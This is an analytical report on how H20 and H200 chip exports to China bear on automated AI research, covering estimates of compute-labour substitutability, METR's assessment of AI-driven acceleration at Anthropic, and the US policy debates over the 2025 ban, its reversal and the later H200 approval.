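Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. Over that time computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are good substitutes, but if they keep the ratio steady, they need both.

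The answer depends almost entirely on how one measures the compute:

| What labour is combined with | σ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Total research compute | 2.58 | Labour can readily replace compute |
| Number of experiments near the scale of the largest models | −0.10 | Labour cannot replace experiments |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, where extra labour adds nothing. The estimates differ because the largest models grew so quickly. Although each chip operation became much cheaper, an experiment at the scale of the latest model became more expensive, and its cost rose faster than wages.

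Both estimates use weak data. The data set has only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the second estimate because it keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so experiments per employee can change only when the number of employees does.

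The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated, and a different method lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call this result qualitatively similar, but it is below 1. In the equal-weights example, the lower estimate reduces the gain from ten times the labour from 4.6 to 2.9, and it reduces the gain from 900 times the labour from about 300 to 15.

The disagreement is over whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Sometimes they can't, and one of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so someone who tested it only on small models might have given up on it.

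In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to describe a mixture-of-experts design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. If a company discovers the design and then trains on more chips, part of what looks like progress in algorithms is due to the chips. Progress on a fixed stock of chips would therefore be slower than past progress suggests. Davidson thinks the difference is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. But for a country that can't train at the largest scale, such discoveries would be harder to make and less useful.

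### How AI 2027 divides the chips

Dean's supplement to *AI 2027* forecasts how a leading company would divide its computing power as it automates its research:

| Period | Running AI researchers | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 4% |
| 2026 | 4% | 6% |
| First quarter of 2027 | 6% | 14% |
| Last quarter of 2027 | 6% | 35% |

Dean keeps the share of chips running automated researchers at 6% because a higher share would leave the company with plenty of research labour but too few chips for its experiments. By the end of 2027, the company has the equivalent of about 15 million H100s, with more than 5 million running experiments and about 900,000 running automated researchers.

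This split implies that extra copies add little to research speed. In the Cobb-Douglas case, a company makes the fastest progress by dividing its chips between labour and experiments in proportion to their weights in the formula. A split of 6 to 35 gives labour a weight of about 0.15, so ten times as many copies would speed up research by only 40%, and twice as many by 11%.

Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess. It also understates the demand for inference, because the company uses another 22% of its chips to generate synthetic data, and nearly all its training is post-training, mostly reinforcement learning. Chips that are good at inference but poor at training would therefore have many other uses.

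### Evidence from 2026

The clearest success for large numbers of copies came from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is roughly a century of continuous work for a single agent. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.)

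Mathematics needs few experiments. Agents can work on different parts of a proof at once, and software can check the result without training a model. About 1,400 H20s could run 10,000 agents at 56 copies per server, the figure from the last section's example. OpenAI's model was probably much larger than the one in that example and would need more chips. Still, in a field like this, more inference chips lead almost directly to more research, provided that the model is good enough.

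Sciences that depend on experiments seem different. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a Google, Google DeepMind and MIT survey of 637 American and British researchers. Respondents reported saving about seven hours a week by using AI, but nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing.

AI research falls between these cases, and some of it needs only experiments that take little compute. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This kind of task suits AI well because one can test each change by running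 the script. The pilot also compared two models of different quality, so it did not measure the effect of running more copies.

Agents did much worse when they had to come up with a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could match a training technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time on experiments. Computing power was evidently not the only thing limiting the agents. If no copy can find the idea, running ten times as many may not help much. The test covered only one technique, so it can't show how agents would do on others.

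OpenAI's internal figures are similarly uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for its inference systems.

#### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on extensive access to the company, estimates that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

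Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was giving a personal view.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts in response. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of their scenario. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, the most bullish of them put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

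A 1.7-fold speed-up is too small to show whether experiments will become a bottleneck. In the equal-weights example, it requires 2.5 times the labour if σ is 2.58, 2.9 times if σ is 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case) and 5.7 times if σ is 0.5. All three increases in labour are believable, and the cases diverge sharply only once labour has grown much further.

Part of the speed-up may also have come from experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

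progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Under this formula, doubling progress takes 3.5 times the labour if compute is fixed, but only twice the labour if compute also doubles. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips. Allowing for those extra chips, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

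In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI labour explains the acceleration. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests this was because it adopted the same kind of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

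#### Pretraining loss at OpenAI

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on text from OpenAI's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

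The timing fits with AI agents taking over more of the research, but accumulated human research, followed by larger training runs on chips that were already available, could explain most of the jump, according to *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong (gw, 2026). gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the change as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

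The slow period before 2026 may also be partly due to how progress was measured. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the figures don't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the progress after GPT-4. The post treats the acceleration as real but notes that GPT-5.2's loss was hardly better than that of GPT-4, a far weaker model. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Kaplan (2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's own loss curve.

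The loss figures are therefore weaker evidence for the effect of extra copies than METR's assessment of Anthropic is. They show that research produced results faster, but not how much agents, people and chips each contributed.

### What this means for the H20 and the H200

The H20 can run automated AI researchers but is poor at running their experiments. One H200 matches about two H20s for running the researchers, but as many as 6.7 for experiments that are mostly training.

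The value of an H20 depends on what other chips the buyer has. Suppose a laboratory owns 100 H200s, and that labour and experiments have equal weights in the Cobb-Douglas function. It would use 50 H200s for each. If it bought 100 H20s, it could run automated researchers on all of them and move 25 H200s from labour to experiments. Research would go 50% faster. Another 100 H200s would have doubled its speed, so to this laboratory an H20 is worth half an H200. A laboratory with only H20s would have to run its experiments on them too, and would make 27% as much progress as one with the same number of H200s.

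An H20 can therefore ease the experiment bottleneck by freeing a better chip for experiments. This works only while the laboratory has better chips running researchers. If it divided its 100 H200s in the proportions Dean forecasts for late 2027, only 15 would be running researchers, and 30 H20s could replace them. Any further H20s would mainly add copies that compete for the same experiments.

A Chinese laboratory could run its automated researchers on H20s and its experiments on other chips, including non-Nvidia chips such as Huawei's 910C. A laboratory with H200s wouldn't need a second type of chip, because it could switch the H200s between researchers and experiments as its needs change.

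The H20 is more useful for reinforcement learning experiments than its processing power suggests. In an experiment where the model spends most of the time generating attempts, the H200's advantage would be closer to twofold than to 6.7-fold. The H20 is weakest in pretraining experiments, which are nearly all processing.

### A country with many researchers and few chips

China has many AI researchers but is short of advanced chips. How much it would gain from more copies depends on whether labour can replace experiments. The table shows how many times faster research would become in an imaginary country with a fifth as much experiment compute, relative to its research labour, as in the equal-weights example.

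| σ | Ten times the labour | Five times the experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

If labour can readily replace compute, extra copies are worth more to this country than to one with plenty of chips, which would get only a 4.6-fold gain from ten times the labour. The copies could make up for the country's lack of experiments by designing better ones and running them at smaller scales, so H20s would be a valuable purchase. If labour can't replace experiments, ten times as many researchers would speed up the country's research by just 20%, and it would gain far more from H200s.

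The speedup also depends on how many human researchers a country already has. Suppose AI copies can fully replace people, and two countries each add copies equivalent to 10,000 researchers. A country that starts with 2,000 people would have six times as much labour, while one that starts with 10,000 would have twice as much. In the Cobb-Douglas case, research would go 2.4 times as fast as before in the first country and 1.4 times as fast in the second.

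But agents can't yet fully replace people, and for now this may favour the country with more researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour as a separate possible bottleneck. If AI can do only some parts of research, each additional inference chip is worth less as the number of chips per researcher grows. As long as agents need people to direct them, as they still do at OpenAI, a country with more researchers can supervise more copies, but it also needs enough chips to test what the copies propose.

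## The H20 ban and its reversal

The US government stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume, but Nvidia delivered hardly any afterward. Analysts who wanted a ban argued that inference had become essential to AI development, and a few argued that the chips would run automated researchers. Officials gave other reasons for both the ban and its reversal.

### The April licence requirement

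In early 2025, Nvidia could sell H20s in China without a licence. Somala cited an estimate that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China. Demand grew after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January. At the start of April, the technology news site The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. IFP divided that sum by an average price of about $12,000 and got 1.3 million chips, enough to more than double China's stock.

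Members of Congress from both parties were already asking for controls. In December 2024 the Biden administration had barred exports of HBM to China but left the H20, which is packaged with HBM, unrestricted. The administration "did not finish the job", according to an April letter published by the Senate Banking Committee.

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export H20s to China. On 14 April, it added that the requirement would apply indefinitely. That same day, *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* (Hausenloy, 2025) still said that sales would continue, because the Trump administration had reportedly paused its plans for new controls after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago. Nvidia announced the licence requirement the next day and said it expected $5.5 billion in charges, according to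 Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

Nvidia ultimately took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and for supplies it had committed to buy (Nvidia, 2025). The government had formally required only a licence, but this was a ban in practice because officials did not start reviewing applications until late July.

### The July reversal and what Nvidia delivered

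On 14 July, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the US government had promised to grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the decision was part of negotiations with Beijing over rare earth minerals (Nextgov, *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China*, 2025).

Some Chinese customers had licences by late August. Paoli (2025) reports in *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street’s sky-high expectations, but the stock fell* that US officials said they expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed sales, an arrangement that also covered Nvidia's competitor AMD. But Nvidia said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on 27 August that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment, and that Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under the licences. The company thought it could ship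 $2 billion to $5 billion worth by October if the geopolitical problems eased.

Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* mentions that the Chinese government warned companies against using the H20. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s from August to October. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), chief financial officer Colette Kress said that large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitics and growing competition in China. The company's next annual report (*Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*) puts its total revenue under the August licences at about $60 million.

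The table converts Nvidia's figures into chips at IFP's price of $12,000 each.

| Period | H20 sales | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Late January to early April 2025, sold before the licence requirement | $4.6 billion | 380,000 |
| April 2025, blocked | $2.5 billion | 210,000 |
| May to July 2025, Nvidia's forecast of lost sales | $8.0 billion | 670,000 |
| May to July 2025, sold to a customer outside China | $650 million | 54,000 |
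| From August 2025, sold to China under licence | $60 million | 5,000 |

At 56 copies per eight-chip server, the figure from the earlier worked example, 5,000 H20s could run about 35,000 researcher copies. The 1.3 million in the reported orders could have run about 9 million. (Hausenloy wrote that Nvidia had sold $16 billion worth in the first quarter of 2025, but this confuses orders with deliveries.)

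If Nvidia's forecast was right, the licence requirement kept about 875,000 chips out of China in less than four months. After that, US policy was no longer the main obstacle. The July reversal mattered much less than either side expected, because China did not take up the offer. The government's 15% share of $60 million would have been $9 million.

### The case for a ban

Somala's article, published a month before the ban, describes three ways in which inference chips lead to more capable AI:

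- **Reasoning models.** These models give better answers when they generate more text before answering, so more inference means better performance. They also produce high-quality synthetic data. Developers can use it to train a better base model and turn that into a better reasoning model, which produces better data.
- **Agents.** An agent runs for long periods and responds to its surroundings, so it needs inference continuously. Some agents also learn from experience through reinforcement learning.
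- **Automated research.** More inference chips can run more AI researchers, the argument examined in the last section.

Reasoning models and agents already existed in early 2025, while automated research was mostly a forecast. Most advocates of a ban relied on what already existed, so their case could succeed even if AI systems never became good researchers. IFP's article on the H20 orders bases its case on synthetic data, reinforcement learning and the extra computation that reasoning models use. When the government announced the licence requirement, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed it for the same three reasons in MacKenzie's statement, *ARI Applauds Decision to Restrict H20s*.

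#### Why Somala wanted to act early

Somala responds to the objection that automated researchers did not exist yet by arguing that export controls take a year or two to have their full effect, because companies keep using the chips they already own. The delay is longer for inference, since old chips stay useful for it long after they become too slow for frontier training. If the United States waited until inference was decisive, China would already have the chips.

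Nvidia's account supports this, though the company has an interest in saying that its chips last. Kress said in November 2025 that A100s shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation. The 380,000 H20s Nvidia sold in early 2025 could likewise be running agents well into the 2030s.

But if old chips last, China's existing chips matter more too, and a ban achieves less. Somala estimates that a chip one generation old might deliver 60–70% of the current generation's inference performance. China had large stocks of such chips, many owned by companies that had bought them in 2023 to build their own models and then given up. These chips sat in scattered clusters, which were poor for training a large model but good enough for running one. Somala concludes that China's inference capacity would grow whatever the United States did, so a ban on the H20 could only slow the growth. The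 ban could still have slowed it a lot, because pending orders exceeded China's existing stock of H20s.

Somala's estimate of Chinese efficiency is less convincing. R1 cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1, according to the article, so with a thirtyfold efficiency advantage China could run twice as much inference as the United States on a fifteenth of the hardware. This calculation applies the efficiency gain only to China, but DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too. Somala notes that Chinese laboratories could keep future methods secret, which would give them a real advantage until others caught up.

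#### The 20% figure and the shortage of chips

The claim that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference appears throughout the debate. IFP took it from a November 2023 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, published weeks after the rule that the H20 was designed to satisfy. Somala adds that the H20 also takes 25% less time between tokens when it handles few requests at once. *National Security Experts Urge Lutnick to Stop Sales of Nvidia AI Chips* (Li, 2025) reports that by July 2025 former officials were telling the Commerce Department that the H20 outperformed the H100 at inference. As explained earlier, the H20 outperforms the H100 at decode but not at prefill.

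IFP also argued that Nvidia could not make enough chips for everyone, so each H20 for China took up manufacturing capacity that could have gone to a better chip for an American buyer. That is plausible for future orders. Wu's *H20 Back in the Chinese Market* reports that Nvidia ordered another 300,000 H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC, at the end of July. The argument applies less to the orders the government blocked in April, because Nvidia had already made many of those chips or committed to paying for their parts, which is why it had to take a $4.5 billion charge.

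### The supercomputer rule

IFP also argued that the H20 sales were probably illegal already. Besides the limits on TPP and performance density, another rule forbids exporting many weaker chips to China if they will go into a supercomputer, which it defines as a system that can do 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations a second in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. An exporter breaks the rule if it knows about the intended use, which includes being aware that the use is highly probable.

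IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s reach that speed and would fit into roughly 15,300 cubic feet. To stay within the rule, the three buyers would have had to spread 1.3 million chips over nearly 500 separate clusters. Companies normally prefer large clusters, so IFP thought the size of the orders alone obliged Nvidia to investigate.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), repeated the argument in a letter of 18 July but put the threshold at about 4,550 H20s. The difference seems to come from the number format. IFP used the chip's speed of 74 trillion operations a second in TF32, a less precise format for AI that Nvidia counts as 32-bit. The H20 does only 44 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which gives Moolenaar's number. At his threshold, the buyers would have needed about 290 clusters, which is still implausible.

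The higher threshold weakens IFP's second piece of evidence, which concerned Tencent, more than the first. Tencent had reportedly used H20s to train its Hunyuan-Large model. IFP calculated that this would have taken four to nine months on fewer than 2,700 chips, whereas DeepSeek trained a model of similar size in under two months. IFP concluded that Tencent had probably used a larger, illegal cluster. With 4,550 chips, the same training would have taken two to five months, so Tencent could have stayed within the limit without being unusually slow. IFP also acknowledges that the instructions Tencent published with the model cover only fine-tuning.

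The government imposed the April requirement because it was concerned that the chips would power Chinese supercomputers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025). IFP's reason for supporting controls was similar. Its article cannot have caused the decision, because it came out six days after the government first told Nvidia about the requirement, but IFP had already proposed controls on inference chips in March.

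The supercomputer rule is a poor fit for the argument about automated researchers because it limits how much computing power a buyer can put in one place. Training a large model requires that concentration, but running copies of it does not. Five hundred small clusters could run about as many researcher copies as one large cluster built from the same chips.

### Leicht's case for selling

Leicht sets out what may be the strongest argument for exporting the H20, but is unsure whether it succeeds. The H20 can run finished models and help improve them, but a country that could buy only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model. In Leicht's account, the US controls that began in 2022 targeted frontier development and deliberately left the rest of China's economy alone. China adapted by starting to build its own supply of training chips and planning to spread AI through its economy, which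 takes a lot of inference.

A ban on the H20 would suggest to Chinese leaders that the United States now wanted to hold back China's economic growth. Leicht thinks they might respond drastically, for example by sabotaging American AI projects, starting a secretive state programme, restricting mineral exports or speeding up plans for Taiwan. In 2025 the United States was ahead and the competition was mostly commercial, so the United States had more to lose from upsetting this balance than from letting China have more inference capacity.

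The argument is weakest in its distinction between inference and training. China never had only H20s, and as the last section showed, a laboratory can use them for inference and free its better chips for training and experiments. Leicht knows this objection and replies that Beijing would see a limit on China's total computing power as an attack on its economy, even if the Americans cared only about frontier models. This is reasonable, but the argument now depends on predicting how China would react.

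Automated research makes the distinction even harder to maintain. A chip that serves customers during the day can run automated AI researchers at night, so the United States cannot supply China's economy with inference without also supplying its laboratories. Leicht does not discuss this. The article also plays down the extra inference on the grounds that it would matter for only a few years, until Chinese factories caught up. If AI takes over AI research in those years, as the AI Futures Project now expects, they are the worst years to give a competitor more capacity.

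Events in 2025 gave Leicht's prediction mixed support. Wu describes the July reversal as a bargain in which China offered rare earths and market access in return for chips. China had ways to pressure the United States, as Leicht feared, but the two countries were also fighting over tariffs, so it is hard to say how much of the pressure had to do with the H20. China's later warnings against the chip fit the prediction less well. If China's economic plans depended on American inference chips, it had good reason to buy them when it could. Leicht blames the warnings on Washington's changes of mind.

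Leicht's own main doubt is that every H20 China buys lets it send a comparable Huawei chip abroad, where it would compete with American products. This was a serious objection because the Trump administration wanted the world to use American AI.

### Dependence on American technology

Nvidia and the administration argued mostly about market share. Huang had long said that export controls would encourage Chinese companies to develop alternatives and would shut American ones out of a market he put at $50 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Part of Nvidia's strength is CUDA, the software platform for programming its chips, which has more than four million developers by Wu's count. If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips, they will keep writing for CUDA, and Huawei will find it harder to win them over.

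Lutnick said on 15 July that the aim was to sell enough chips that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). Quartz reports that he called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, described the H20 as "heavily deprecated", according to Export Compliance Daily, and hoped that American AI would become a world standard like the dollar, according to Financial News.

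Critics of the sales disputed the ranking. In a letter of 28 July organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), 20 national security experts called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China’s frontier AI capabilities, not an outdated AI chip". "Fourth best" makes sense as a ranking by processing power, but the H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100. Moolenaar thought the H20 should be judged against the chips that China could make in large numbers, rather than against American ones, and by that standard it was far ahead.

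Hausenloy doubted that the sales would slow Huawei, since China had been investing billions in its own chip industry for two decades and would continue regardless. Moolenaar argued that a ban would not simply move customers to Huawei, because Huawei could not make enough chips. BIS thought Huawei could make 200,000 advanced chips in all of 2025, and Nvidia sold almost twice that many H20s between late January and early April.

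Selling the H20 to make Chinese companies dependent on it also gives them computing power they would otherwise lack, because they will depend on it only if it is better than the chips they can get at home or if they can't get enough chips there. An administration that wanted the dependence therefore had to accept the extra capacity. That could still have been worthwhile if the sales were small or the damage to Huawei was large. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Huawei already had an equivalent chip. If so, the sales would have done little harm but also created little dependence.

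In Beijing in July, Huang also said that half of the world's AI researchers were in China and that American companies therefore needed to compete there, according to Fortune (2025). That is a good reason for a company selling to developers to be in the market, but it also gives people worried about automated research a reason for caution. A country with many researchers can direct many AI agents, and chips are the main thing it lacks.

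In August, Moolenaar suggested a compromise in another letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). The United States would sell China chips only slightly better than the best that China could make in commercial quantities, and would hold China's total computing power to 10% of the American total. The sales would keep China somewhat dependent on American chips, and the cap would limit how many copies China could run.

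### Whether automated research influenced the decisions

Officials did not cite automated research as a reason for either the ban or its reversal in 2025. They justified the April requirement by the risk that the chips could be used in supercomputers. In July they spoke of dependence on American technology and of trade. Lutnick said, "We put [the chips] in the trade deals with the magnets," and Bessent called the H20 controls "a negotiating chip". In a letter of 27 July, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) quoted both remarks and contrasted them with June testimony in which Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, denied that the administration used export controls as leverage in trade talks.

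Some supporters of the ban had recommended it as leverage. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) wrote to the Commerce Department that limiting H20 exports would strengthen the administration's position on trade. But export controls work as leverage only if the government is willing to give them up, and in July it gave up the H20 ban.

Congress did not take up the research argument either. Moolenaar's July letter cites IFP's article, but only for its claim about supercomputers. He worried instead that the H20 had helped DeepSeek build R1, that China's military would benefit, and that free Chinese models would take over the world market. The Democrats' letter is mainly about the misuse of export controls in trade talks. The 20 experts argued that AI developed in China would support its armed forces, according to a press release from Americans for Responsible Innovation.

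Outside government, Somala made the argument explicitly, and others came close. Hausenloy wrote that a country's chips determine "the size of their digital labor force", but expected the H20 to help China deploy AI widely rather than build better models. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, supported the ban in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It predicted AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by late 2026 or 2027. Anthropic based its case for chip controls mainly on the computing power needed to create such models. It did not conclude that inference chips would limit the number of geniuses, though this follows if each is a running copy of a model.

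Officials may have been influenced by these arguments without saying so, but they took no public position on how many automated AI researchers China should be able to run.

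## The H200 approval and what followed

In December 2025 the US government agreed to let China buy the H200, which is good at training as well as inference. By May 2026 it had licensed the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200s and comparable chips to Chinese companies. China let in only a small share of them, much as it had with the H20. Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China in November 2026.

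### Refusing the B30A and approving the H200

The Trump administration first considered a newer chip, the B30A, which has about half the B300's performance at about half the price. A buyer could match a B300 cluster with twice as many B30As, and IFP calculated that such a training cluster would cost only about 20% more. Trump rejected the B30A during trade negotiations with China, and the administration settled on that position in November 2025. Trump's explanation was that only the United States would have the most advanced AI chips.

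The H200 fitted that explanation because it belongs to the older Hopper generation. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China, and that its competitor AMD could sell the comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) that the change followed a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The change was abrupt, coming soon after federal prosecutors had brought criminal cases over attempts to smuggle H100s and H200s into China.

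For running copies of an AI researcher, the H200 that Trump approved is about as good per chip as the B30A he had refused, even though the B30A is from a newer generation. The B30A has nearly twice the H200's TPP, but mainly because the export rules count its 4-bit speed. At 8 bits it is only about 14% faster. The two have almost the same amount of memory, and the H200's memory bandwidth is 20% higher.

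### The case for and against the sale

Supporters argued that the H200 was a generation old and that refusing to sell it helped Huawei. In a January statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

The H200 came out in 2024 with a processor from 2022, but in December 2025 American companies still relied heavily on chips from its generation, known as Hopper. Eighteen of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters, including the top seven, mainly used Hoppers. In June 2025, Hoppers supplied more than 70% of the computing power in xAI's main cluster. IFP knew of no published model trained on Blackwells, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Companies had used earlier generations for frontier training for about four years on average, and if that pattern held, they would use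 Hoppers through 2026.

The argument about the H200's age grew stronger as deliveries slipped. Few H200s reached China before August 2026, near the end of the period in which IFP expected Hoppers to be used for frontier training. The delay reduced their value for inference less, because old chips can keep running models for years. In any case, a Chinese buyer would compare the H200 with Huawei's chips, and Huawei did not plan to match it until the end of 2027.

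#### The cost of training on H200s

IFP estimates that a Chinese laboratory could build an H200 cluster as powerful for training as an American cluster of B300s for about 50% more money. The calculation goes as follows:

- **Servers.** Eight H200s perform 16,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and eight B300s perform 36,000 trillion, so the laboratory would need 2.25 times as many servers. Each costs about 55% as much, which makes the total bill for servers 1.23 times as high.
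- **Networking.** This cost rises with the number of servers, to 2.25 times as much.
- **Energy.** An H200 server draws about two-thirds as much power as a B300 server, so energy costs 1.5 times as much.

In a typical cluster, servers account for 71% of the cost, networking for 19% and energy for 10%. With these weights, the H200 cluster would cost about 1.45 times as much as the B300 cluster. IFP expected the Chinese government to pay part of the difference and allowed for up to $15 billion in subsidies.

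The estimate assumes that both countries train with 8-bit arithmetic. If American companies learned to train in pure 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 and other Hopper chips can't do, an equally powerful H200 cluster would cost about five times as much as theirs.

#### Whether refusal helps Huawei

Supporters of the sale repeated an argument from the H20 debate. IFP replied, as Moolenaar had about the H20, that Huawei could not meet existing demand, so H200s would add to China's computing power without taking sales from Huawei. McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, published around the same time, also found Huawei far behind in the quality and number of its chips.

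The argument is stronger when applied to software. The software for Huawei's chips often malfunctions, especially in large clusters, and expert users such as DeepSeek could help fix it. A complete American ban might push the Chinese government to send more Huawei chips to those users. IFP acknowledges this but points out that the government had already made DeepSeek work with Huawei even though DeepSeek owned Nvidia chips, and that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run as a result. IFP adds that better software is of little use without enough chips to run it.

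That last reply is convincing for the next year or two but less so over a longer period, because software that Chinese engineers fix now will still work when Huawei has more chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, to raise its output of them 2.75-fold during 2026.

Critics also worried about American supply, as they had with the H20, because Hopper and Blackwell chips compete for much of the same memory, manufacturing and packaging capacity.

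### Blackwell's thirtyfold advantage

If Blackwells were really 30 times better than the H200 for inference, as Nvidia's marketing says, selling H200s would hardly affect the American lead in running AI researchers. IFP reduces the figure in three steps:

| Step | Divide by | Blackwell's remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's claim, per chip | | 30 times |
| Allow for 4-bit arithmetic | 2 | 15 times |
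| Allow for links between chips | 3.5 | 4.3 times |
| Allow for price | 2.5 | 1.7 times |

Nvidia ran the model at 4 bits on Blackwells and at 8 bits on H200s. The H200 can't calculate at 4 bits, but it can store a model's parameters at 4 bits and convert them to 8 for the calculation. This halves the memory traffic from the parameters, the usual limit on decode speed. Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed would help more with prefill, but IFP found that companies were only beginning to use it.

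Nvidia's test used a large mixture-of-experts model spread across many chips and required that each user get tokens quickly. This setup suits Blackwells, which are linked in much larger groups than H200s. In Nvidia's own data, H200s use their processors 3.5 times less efficiently when a model is spread over 64 chips with slower links.

IFP removes this penalty because many models don't need such large groups and because H200s might be connected in groups of more than eight. In 2023 Nvidia advertised a switch that could join 256 Hoppers, but it now sells that switch only for groups of eight. IFP suspects that Nvidia disabled the larger groups in software. Google once joined 16 older A100s by connecting two groups of eight. A Chinese company might manage something similar, though none is known to have done so.

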